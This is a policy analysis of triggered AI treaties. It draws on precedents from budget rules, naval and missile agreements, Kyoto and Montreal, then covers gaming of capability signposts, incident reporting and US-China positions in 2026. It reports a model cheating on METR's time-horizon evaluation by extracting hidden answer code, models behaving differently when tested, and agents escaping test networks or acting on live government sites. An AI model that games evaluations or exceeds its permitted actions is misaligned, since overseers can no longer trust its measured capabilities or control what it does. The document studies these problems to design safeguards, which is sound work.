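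European governments have had similar trouble enforcing limits on one another. EU rules cap government deficits at 3% of national output. In November 2003, with France and Germany both above the cap for a second year, the European Commission proposed the next step towards fines. Too few finance ministers voted for it, and the ministers suspended the procedure instead. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004 but did not force the ministers to approve the next step, and governments loosened the rules in 2005.

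From 2011, a fine that the European Commission proposed for a euro country stood unless a large majority of ministers rejected it. Yet in 2016 the Commission recommended cancelling the fines for Spain and Portugal, and the ministers agreed. The new voting rule had moved the political pressure from the ministers to the Commission.

The *debt brake* in Germany's constitution has an escape clause with a repayment condition. Adopted in 2009, the brake limits the federal government's structural deficit (the part not caused by the business cycle) to 0.35% of national output. In a natural disaster or an emergency beyond the state's control, a majority of all members of parliament can suspend the limit, but they must adopt a repayment plan. Parliament used this clause for 2020 through 2023. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court enforced the clause's conditions by striking down the transfer of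 €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing to a climate fund.

The clause allowed a temporary suspension, which suited a pandemic but did not help when Germany expected to spend more on defence for many years. The coalition government collapsed in November 2024 amid a dispute over borrowing. In March 2025, two-thirds majorities in both houses changed the constitution to exempt defence spending above 1% of national output and to allow a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects.

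### The American cuts of 2013

One American budget trigger did fire and stay in force for a while. In 2011 Congress asked a bipartisan committee to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years, with automatic cuts to follow if it failed. The committee failed. Congress postponed the cuts by two months and made the first round smaller, but about $85 billion of cuts took effect on 1 March 2013.

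Congress then softened the cuts. In April, unpaid leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights across the country, and within a week Congress let the aviation agency use other money to end the leave. In December, Congress restored about $63 billion in spending over the following two years.

The 2013 cuts went ahead because the two parties could not agree on what should replace them. Many Republicans preferred the cuts to higher taxes, and many Democrats would not accept a replacement made up only of other cuts. Stopping a fee cut under the Medicare formula also took a new law, but hardly anyone in either party wanted doctors to lose a quarter of their fees, so Congress passed one 17 times.

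### Security triggers that governments carried out

In the London Naval Treaty of 1936, the United States, Britain and France limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches. Because Japan had walked out of the negotiations, the treaty let the gun limit rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted the smaller size by April 1937. The limit rose, and the United States switched to 16-inch guns because its designers had planned turrets that could take either size. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns and kept them.

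The treaty also had an *escalator clause*, similar to one in the 1930 treaty, that let a party exceed the limits if a state outside the agreement did so. In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building larger battleships. Japan refused to say, so they invoked the clause and raised the limit to 45,000 tons that June. They were right that Japan was building larger ships but underestimated their size, which was about 64,000 tons. The three parties kept a common framework until war broke out in 1939, though by then it restrained them less.

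In December 1979, NATO used a trigger to put pressure on the Soviet Union, which had been deploying new missiles aimed at Western Europe. NATO governments offered to negotiate limits, and decided that if the talks failed, the United States would place 572 missiles in Western Europe from 1983. The Americans built the missiles and prepared the bases during the negotiations. The talks produced no agreement, and the first missiles arrived in Britain in November 1983, despite some of the largest protests in postwar Europe.

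The promise also survived changes of government. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor who had pressed for it, lost office in 1982, and most of his party later turned against it. His successor, Helmut Kohl, won parliament's approval for the deployment on 22 November 1983. Soviet negotiators walked out the next day, but in 1987 the two superpowers signed a treaty to destroy all their missiles of this type. Historians disagree about how much the deployment contributed to that treaty.

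Governments can also escape a trigger by leaving the agreement. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its average greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 6% below their 1990 level, but its emissions rose well above the 1990 level. A party that missed its target had to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. Canada gave one year's notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect two weeks before the end of 2012. Its environment minister said that staying in would have cost about C$14 billion.

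A treaty between two states ends when either one leaves. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let either superpower withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002 to build missile defences that the treaty prohibited.

### Why some triggers held

| Trigger | Who could stop or avoid it | Who wanted it to go ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deficit targets | Congress and the president | Few, once the cuts were large | Congress moved the targets and undid most of the later cuts |
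| Medicare fee formula | Congress and the president | Almost nobody | One cut, then 17 overrides |
| EU deficit procedure, 2003 | A minority of finance ministers | Other ministers, but too few | Ministers suspended it |
| US cuts of 2013 | Congress and the president | Many members, compared with the alternatives | The cuts took effect, and Congress later softened them |
| Naval limits | The three parties | All three | The limits rose |
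| NATO missiles | NATO governments | The United States and most host governments | The missiles arrived |
| Kyoto penalty | Canada, by leaving | The other parties, who could not keep Canada in | Canada left |

An automatic default is not enough by itself, because the Medicare formula had one and did not hold. The triggers that held had support from somebody who could block a retreat. The cap may have such a supporter, because the state that is behind gains from it and can refuse to suspend it. If both states want to drop the cap, they can do so regardless of its terms.

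Preparation also made it easy for the United States to go ahead, because its missiles and gun turrets were ready before the trigger. This gives A and B another reason to train inspectors and count chips early, and to have companies install controls that can stop a training run quickly.

This comparison covers seven cases picked for their variety, and other factors could explain each outcome. It is also a limited guide to the cap, because none of the seven made a government give up something it believed it needed for its security, and the two security triggers that worked best allowed governments to build weapons. NATO could carry out its threat without Soviet cooperation, so A and B should each have a response they can carry out alone. If A ignores the cap, B should be free to exceed it too, even though that makes the world more dangerous.

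### An escape clause for A and B

The treaty already forbids either state to opt out of a step. A and B could add one narrow exception to the cap before they ratify:

1. *Notice.* A state may exceed the cap for one training run if it tells the other state and the panel 30 days ahead how large the run will be, where it will take place and what it is for. It doesn't need permission or have to prove an emergency.
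2. *Limits.* The run may use at most three times the cap. Inspectors watch it, and the joint team tests the model before anyone uses it. Incident reporting continues.
3. *Compensation.* From the day of the notice, the state's developers start no other run larger than a tenth of the cap. This halt lasts as long as training efficiency takes to triple, according to the joint team's latest estimate. The other state's developers carry on under the cap.
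4. *Time limit.* The run must end within 90 days of the notice, and the cap then applies again without a vote. Each state may use the exception once, no later than 23 months after the cap begins.
5. *Review.* Within 30 days of the end of the run, the panel reports whether the state has kept to these terms, and it checks the halt every month until it ends. If it finds a breach, the other state may exceed the cap by the same amount. The two states discuss the price at their next regular session. They can raise it by agreement, but lowering it takes a new ratification.
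6. *Outsiders.* If both states agree that a developer in a third state has exceeded the cap, they may raise their own caps to the size of that run for six months.
7. *Leaving.* A state that wants to leave the treaty gives 24 months' notice and remains bound until then.

In exchange, A would have to halt its other training, because giving B computing time would be too small a sacrifice. At full speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish a run of three times the original cap in about four days. Even if A gave B twice that much computing time, A would lose the use of only one such cluster for about a week.

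The halt sets A back by about as much time as the larger run gains. Tripling a run's compute gives the same benefit as tripling training efficiency, which takes developers 12 months in the slow scenario and about seven in the fast one. A therefore has little reason to use the exception in ordinary times. The halt also affects A's other developers, who will lobby against using the clause. Their losses are as easy to identify as those of the company that wants the run.

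A and B can't know in advance whether this price is below *K*, the most that each would pay to keep the agreement. They may also disagree about what the price should be. Rosendorff and Milner expect a government that its industry can easily capture to want a lower price, so the state with the more powerful AI companies will probably argue for a shorter halt.

The exception is limited to three times the cap because a state cannot give back what it learns from a run. The cap starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the exception initially allows 3 × 10²⁵, or 30% of the compute needed to train a 160-hour model. The cap falls every six months as training becomes more efficient. In the fast scenario, the exception could still allow only about three quarters of the necessary compute just before a cut. Once the cap reaches its floor of 10²⁴ FLOP, the margin keeps shrinking. It disappears after about 23 months, so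 the exception closes then.

The halt begins when notice is given because governments tend to keep putting off a burden they can postpone, as Congress did with scheduled cuts to doctors' fees. Most of the halt still comes after the training run, so A could take the new model and then break its promise to halt. B is protected by the monthly check and by its right to exceed the cap if A does this.

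The treaty requires 24 months' notice to leave because AI progresses quickly. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the cap takes effect about a year after the 20-hour reading that starts preparations for it. If the treaty required only one year's notice, as Kyoto did, a state could give notice at that reading and leave just as the cap took effect. With 24 months, it would be bound for the cap's first year. The 24-month period is four times as long as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's, and a parliament that accepts everything else may still refuse it.

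## Guarding the triggers against gaming

If A shows the joint testers a weaker model and hides its best one, it can avoid the cap without paying to use the escape clause or giving notice to leave. The treaty's other protections work only if the readings are accurate.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist studying attempts to control the money supply, found in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to steer people. This is now called *Goodhart's law*, and it applies to any signpost that triggers an obligation. Today A's companies lose nothing when their models' time horizon rises, so they have no reason to hide it. Once a reading of 88 hours triggers a cap, they will want to score just below that.

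| Stage | How to cheat | What A or B might do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Split the work or stay just under the limit | Let two companies each train part of a model and combine the parts |
| Before the test | Move the work to where nobody measures it | Train at an undeclared site |
| During the test | Shape the result | Present a model that scores lower than it could |
| After an incident | Delay the report or call the event something else | Record a break-in as a software fault |
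| After an incident | Raise a false alarm | Blame the rival's AI agents for an intrusion they did not commit |
| Before the limit applies | Rush | Start very large training runs while inspectors prepare the cap |

### Under the line or out of sight

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the main maker of such chips, then released the H800, a version of its H100 limited to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 complied with the restrictions, and DeepSeek used H800s to train the model underlying R1. The United States extended the restrictions to cover the H800 a year after introducing them.

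Splitting is easier to forbid. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and since 1986 it has been a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report. A and B's cap should likewise add up the computation of separate developers who combine their work.

Moving the activity keeps it out of the official record. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own production of CFCs, and all of them were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 by 2010. But emissions began to rise in 2013, and scientists published the increase in 2018. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of it to eastern China, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. The region accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase, according to *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions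 in eastern China* by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The agency's investigators had already found Chinese foam makers using the gas illegally.

Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants. By 2019 the region's annual emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes to roughly 5,000, below their level before the rise.

Nobody in China could switch off instruments in other countries. Even so, five years passed between the start of the rise and its publication, and the stations could detect only gas that had escaped. Foam and other products in eastern China may still hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013. Like the gas still in the foam, a model that A keeps on its own computers leaves B nothing to detect from outside.

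### Shaping the number

Some chemical plants produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste when they make a refrigerant. Under the Kyoto Protocol, they could earn tradable credits for destroying it, and these could be worth more than the destruction cost. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants in developing countries produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits.

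Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later found the same pattern in Russia, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. After crediting began in 2008, two plants generated far more waste gas without a matching rise in useful output. At one of them, waste sulphur hexafluoride, another greenhouse gas, rose from 2% to 16.9% of useful production. Schneider estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million extra credits. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss conceded that the researchers could not prove fraud, only that production rose as soon as it became profitable. National governments alone regulated 97% of the projects under this part of the protocol, according to Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*.

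A and B's escape clause creates a similar temptation. A run above the cap in a third state can let A and B raise their own caps, so A's companies could profit by paying for such a run. The clause should exclude any run that uses money, chips or staff from A or B.

Volkswagen cheated on official emissions tests by installing software in about 11 million diesel cars that recognised a test and fully cleaned the exhaust only then. Researchers who measured emissions in ordinary driving found that some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

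A reading can become unusable even if no company tried to distort it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same testing software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

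| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | Uncertainty interval | What A and B would have to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Nothing |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Joint testing and preparation for the cap |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Everything, including the cap |

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not significantly more capable than other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

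If A and B's treaty referred only to "the time horizon", A's experts would choose 11 hours and B's would choose 270. Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheats has a flaw. If cheating counts as failure, a developer gains from a model that cheats. If it counts as success, a few badly built tasks can trigger the cap. Excluding these attempts can remove the longest tasks, which are the most informative.

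The joint team should instead repair or replace each affected task and run it again within 30 days. If it still can't get a usable result, the existing rule on missing readings should apply, so that the next step binds only the state whose model was tested. That rule gives A a reason to train its models not to cheat. Replacing tasks is expensive, though, because each new 160-hour task takes 480 hours of skilled work.

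### False figures and false accusations

EU governments report their own deficits, which the EU checks against its 3% limit. In April 2008 Greece reported 2.8% for 2007. After inspectors from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, visited Athens, the figure rose to 3.5%, and later to 3.7%.

Worse revisions followed, according to the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010). Between April and October 2009, Greece raised its reported deficit for 2008 from 5.0% to 7.7% of GDP. It also raised its planned deficit for 2009 from 3.7% to 12.5%, partly because of the recession and election-year overspending. Eurostat eventually put the 2009 deficit at 15.4%, according to the financial news site investingLive. *The Greek data crises* traces the problem back to Greece's entry into the euro. The official estimate of the 1999 deficit was 1.6%, but the deficit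 turned out to be 5.8%.

Eurostat had doubted Greece's figures for years. Between 2004 and 2009 it made ten visits and published five formal reservations, but it had no power to audit, and its visits were limited to statistical matters. When it asked about unpaid hospital bills in 2009, the Greek authorities sent health ministry documents certifying the amounts already reported. The Commission found weak methods, poor cooperation between offices and deliberate misreporting, the last of which the EU's rules had not foreseen.

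A and B's joint team would be in Eurostat's position if it could test only the models it was given, so it also needs to see the training records and chip logs for those models and question the staff who keep them. A will dislike this more than the test, since those records reveal its training methods.

A state can also misuse the rules by accusing its rival. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine, and the UN's disarmament office replied that it knew of no such programme. Russia's proposal for a Security Council investigation won only two votes, its own and China's, but Russia faced few consequences for making the accusation.

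B could benefit even from a failed accusation, because it might learn from the records that A has to hand over. The records should therefore go only to the panel's chair, assisted by technicians from third countries. A state whose notices fail twice should lose the right to give notice for a year, though this might also deter well-founded complaints.

### Rushing before the limit applies

In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, starting on 31 March 1976. In the five months before that date, the United States set off several larger explosions in Nevada.

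A and B's cap leaves a similar gap of about three and a half months between an 88-hour reading and the day the cap starts working. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at full speed could finish eight training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each ten times the cap. A would keep all eight models because the cap covers only new runs.

A ban on large runs from an earlier date would just be an earlier cap. A and B could instead remove the reward for rushing. If a run started after any reading of 44 hours and exceeded the cap, its developer could not use or release the model while the cap was in force. Developers could still start such runs, betting that the cap would never take effect, and they would lose nothing if progress stalled and it didn't.

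### Why honest reporters lose

The statistician who sent Eurostat the 15.4% figure faced years of prosecution in Greece. In 2017 a court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for not submitting the figure to his agency's board first.

Incident triggers also penalise honesty. If A reports that its agents broke into somebody's network, joint testing begins and B's testers see A's best models. If A stays silent and nobody finds out, A loses nothing. Let *c* be what reporting costs A, *q* the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway, and *P* the extra penalty for hiding it. Reporting costs *c*, and hiding costs *q*(*c* + *P*) on average, so A does better to report only if:

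*P* > *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*

The penalty must be larger than *c* if half of all hidden incidents are discovered, and larger than 9*c* if only one in ten is.

Companies already face this choice. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials concluded that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI published a detailed account anyway, and California later sued the company over the break-in. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The government processed none of them. A White House task force then told AI developers they must disclose incidents immediately.

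Aviation faced the same problem in 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain, and that the airline had warned its own pilots but not its competitors. The industry and the government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected over two million reports since 1976, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

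Pilots send safety reports to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes the names, and the FAA does not use the reports in enforcement. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and had a clean record for five years. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

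In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a similar exchange for incidents involving AI agents (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a way for organisations to learn from such incidents in confidence. But the newsletter TinyFish points out that regulators and victims would keep their legal rights, so a company's report could help somebody sue it.

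A pilot and former UN official objects in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that the plan has no neutral public body in NASA's role. A reader replied that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies immunity, and that air traffic controllers can see much of what happens without a report. The point about controllers is more serious for A and B, because protection works best when staying silent is risky. The White House task force has since urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the site of the software company Emergent.

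A and B can borrow aviation's distinction between near misses and accidents. If an AI agent escapes its test network but harms no outsider, the company reports it to a custodian in a third country, which removes the names and sends the lessons to both states. Such a report can never start an escalation step, but a break-in at somebody else's systems can still start joint testing. The two states would need one list of reportable events. *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence* (2026), a paper by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes the rules European countries already share on who must report aviation incidents and what they must report. Those countries agreed on such rules as allies with a common regulator, which A and B are not.

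### Defences and their price

After the Greek affair, EU governments gave Eurostat more power to investigate and gave finance ministers the power to fine a euro country for false figures. In 2015 the ministers fined Spain nearly €19 million because the region of Valencia had misreported health spending. A year later they cancelled Spain's fine for missing its deficit target, so governments may find it easier to punish false figures than missed targets. However, €19 million is very little for a country of Spain's size.

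A financial penalty would deter A even less, so the penalty should be a loss of secrecy. If A reports a break-in, joint testing starts in both states as agreed. If A hides one and the panel finds out, only A's models are tested for the first six months, and B sees the models without showing its own.

Unannounced tests need to be able to start without an accusation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but none is known to have done so. A and B should choose sites at random. Suppose A has declared 20 large computing sites and hides a model at one of them. If the team visits two random sites each month, it has a 27% chance of reaching that site within three months and 72% within a year.

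The team can also use training records and outside data on chips to check whether a reading is plausible. If models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP usually reach 160 hours but A's reaches 40, the team should ask why.

| Defence | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent signposts | More false alarms, since any one can start a step | Signposts that rely on the same company's data |
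| Unannounced tests | Interrupted work and a greater risk of espionage | Undeclared sites, and files that staff can move in minutes |
| Outside data | Little, apart from access to training records | Better training methods that leave no trace outside |
| Protection for those who report | Less public blame, and near misses no longer count as triggers | Incidents that nobody looks for |
| Penalties for concealment | Disputes over whether a company hid an incident or overlooked it | Incidents with little chance of coming out |
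| No use of models from rushed runs | Idle models if the cap arrives | A rush before the 44-hour reading, and secret use |

### The manipulation that remains

Even with these defences, A could hold its best model's score down slightly. The team would question a model that scored a quarter of what its training suggested, but if a model's true level were 88 hours, a score of 55 hours would be within the test's usual error, a factor of 1.6. At a four-month doubling time, that would delay the cap by about 2.7 months. B would eventually notice if A's models always scored below the trend, but this could take time because A may finish only two or three leading models a year.

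The states could allow for this by lowering the trigger from 88 hours to 55. The cap would then take effect on time if A reduced its scores by that factor, but 2.7 months early if A was honest, so A would have even more reason to cheat.

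## Judging whether the main AI powers would agree

All these defences assume that A and B sign. In reality the two states that matter most are the United States and China, where the developers of the leading models are based. By early December 2026 they had agreed to talk and to warn each other of AI incidents, but had accepted no limit on training or releasing models.

### Where governments stood in early December 2026

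The call that 22 leaders published on 21 September comes closest to a triggered agreement. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. They didn't specify the capabilities, the body that would set the thresholds or anything states would have to do once they met, so crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting.

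The signatories come from 20 states and the European Commission. The list that the President of Finland published includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

In May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks between their governments on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's state visit in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for incidents. The two governments' summaries, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's name for all AI, and the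 Chinese one uses "AI". The White House says both sides had agreed to use Trump's term.

Neither summary defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line.

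Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The publicly announced results fell short of that. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody gave details of their content or timing. Bessent announced the understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

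In his speech at the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Yet he also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. A treaty between two states would avoid the first objection, but the 22 leaders' institution would not. A cap on training runs would probably face the second objection.

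Xi has asked for more than Trump has, but not for a slowdown. In Shenzhen he called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as saying of AI before the September summit, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that this was China's position too, but that is only his account of China's view. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the two governments to discuss the pace of development, but neither summary of the September outcome mentions it.

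In the United States, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce it. Even if every company kept to it, China would have no right to see the results.

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

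- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The announcement contains no thresholds or consequences. Burnham wants the G20 to sign the compact at its summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Going through the G20 lets Britain negotiate with the United States and China together, but the group normally works by consensus, so either country could insist on a weaker text.

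Compared with A and B's three steps, the American and Chinese position looks like this:

| A and B's step | What the United States and China have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | An agreement in principle to open a channel | A public definition of an incident, and in mid-November a working channel |
| Joint testing | An American hope of exchanging testing methods | Any access to each other's models |
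| A cap on training runs | Nothing | Willingness, at least in Washington |

The second row also has a practical problem. The American government's counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute gets about $10 million a year, the Associated Press reports, or about an eighth of the British institute's budget. A joint team that had to write and staff tests like A and B's would need far more people than $10 million a year pays for.

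### Why a conditional promise is easier to sign

Governments that refuse a cap today might accept one that starts later if a condition is met. This could work in three ways, each relying on an assumption that may not be true of the United States and China.

The simplest reason a government might agree to a conditional cap is that it gives up little until the trigger fires. Suppose the cap is worth −20 to a government that doesn't want it and 50 to one that does. A government that puts the chance of the trigger firing at *p* would value the conditional promise at *p* times the value of the cap.

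| What the government expects | Chance that the trigger fires | Value of a cap now | Value of a triggered cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will soon stop improving | 5% | −20 | −1 |
| AI will improve and become dangerous | 60% | +50 | +30 |
| AI will improve quickly, and whoever leads will benefit | 90% | −20 | −18 |

The first government doesn't expect the trigger to fire, so it would sign in return for almost anything, such as its rival's incident reports. The second does expect it to fire, but the two can sign the same text because that is their only disagreement. The third also expects the trigger to fire but disagrees with the second about what to do then, and making the cap conditional hardly helps resolve that disagreement.

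Trump's public statements put him closer to the third government than to the first. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters after Shenzhen, as Frudd reports. If his administration expected progress to stall, the triggered cap would be an easy concession. Since it expects AI to transform the economy, it sees a trigger that measures ability, like A and B's, as a date on which America must stop. A trigger tied to harm or loss of control would give a later warning, but it might suit such a government better, because a government can believe in rapid progress and still doubt that disaster will follow.

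The second advantage is that nobody knows who will be ahead when the trigger fires. Suppose the cap would then leave the leading state 20 worse off, after counting the danger it avoids, and the other state 30 better off. A state that gives itself an even chance of leading expects to gain 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 30 = 5, while one that is 80% sure of leading expects to lose 10. A state breaks even if it puts its chance of leading at 60%. If A and B were each 70% sure of leading, neither would sign, though their estimates can't both be right.

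Confidence in a lead therefore makes a cap less likely, although it can help to start talks. In the AFP article that The Straits Times carried, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Trump's belief in an American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. The same belief gives him less to gain from an agreement that would stop both sides. Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

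The third advantage is time to prepare, because governments can train inspectors and test measuring methods before anything important depends on them. But all three advantages shrink as the trigger approaches, and A and B's best model is already at 10 hours. If they took a year to agree, roughly the time until the 2027 G20 summit, their best model would reach 80 hours at a four-month doubling time, just below their 88-hour trigger, and both would know who was ahead. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for that summit to act, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026).

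### Reasons to doubt it

A government may sign only because it expects the trigger never to fire. If it does fire, the government will break its promise after the other state has relied on it. This is a fair criticism of any treaty that requires nothing before the trigger fires. The best reply is to require early steps that a state with no intention of complying would dislike, such as passing the enforcement law, declaring its chips and letting the joint team calibrate its tests. If a state signs and then delays these steps, its rival has a warning while there is still time to react. These requirements filter out insincere governments, but not sincere ones that change their minds later.

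Companies could also treat a trigger at 88 hours as permission for everything below it, and cite the treaty whenever a ministry asked them to slow down at 70. This risk is greatest where a government would otherwise have acted alone. Britain is a mild example, because it will put international agreement on safeguards ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks fail, it will have lost time it could have spent on its own law.

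A and B can write into the treaty that its limits are a minimum and that either may set stricter ones at home. This removes the legal excuse for not doing so, but the political excuse remains because each will still hesitate to restrain its companies alone. Where domestic limits are unlikely anyway, as in Washington now, the trigger would displace little domestic regulation.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. Later events partly support this. Trump wanted no change in September but announced joint guardrails in November, while, as KJZZ notes, he faced criticism over a growing number of technology outages and replaced the White House's cyber director. Burnham spoke a week after a cyberattack took services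 offline at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The timing doesn't prove that the attacks changed either man's mind, and Trump's announcement gave no details. Still, the year's incidents seem to have prompted leaders to speak sooner than any forecast did.

If Chatham House is right, there is a case for drafting the treaty now and leaving it unsigned until a crisis makes it acceptable. Governments that start drafting during a crisis tend to produce whatever they can agree on quickly. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, they had adopted conventions on notifying and helping one another after nuclear accidents, but neither convention set safety standards for reactors. A crisis may also drive the two powers apart. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it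 is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not attacked. That makes the incident channel more urgent than its modest legal content suggests. It also makes it risky to rely on a shared crisis to bring about a treaty, since the two sides may not see the crisis as a shared one.

The hardest objection is that the leading country loses more by stopping. Bessent said on his return from Shenzhen that in the AI race the United States "must stay ahead", and presented the military understanding as having "nothing to do with competition". He was right, and that explains why the two sides could reach the understanding. So far they have agreed only on things that don't change their positions in the race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, a move China's government opposed.

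The leader would give up less under a cap than under a full stop. A would keep every model it had already trained, and B couldn't train one as large, so A would keep its lead but lose the chance to widen it. B could also offer A a concession in another area in return for its consent. China and the United States are already bargaining over tariffs and exports of critical minerals, and a concession there might be worth more to Washington than another provision in an AI agreement. But a tariff dispute could then cause the cap to collapse.

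The US is still unlikely to sign a cap soon. The incident channel will probably start working, because both governments want it and would give up little for it. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, described both sides in ThePrint as motivated to manage a cross-border crisis. Exchanging test methods is plausible, and joint tests of downloadable models would be a small step beyond that. Washington would have to change its view of either the danger or its lead before it accepted an automatic limit on training.

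### Whether a signatory would keep its word

A signature is worth having only if each state then prefers to comply. The usual condition is simple. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating, *d* the chance that the other side detects it and *L* what it loses if caught. Cheating does not pay if

*G* < *d* × *L*

If secretly training a model above the cap is worth 10 to A, and B's response would do A 40 in harm, A can expect to gain from cheating if B's chance of catching it is below 10/40, or 25%. With better inspections, B can deter cheating by threatening a smaller penalty, while a heavier penalty can make up for weaker inspections.

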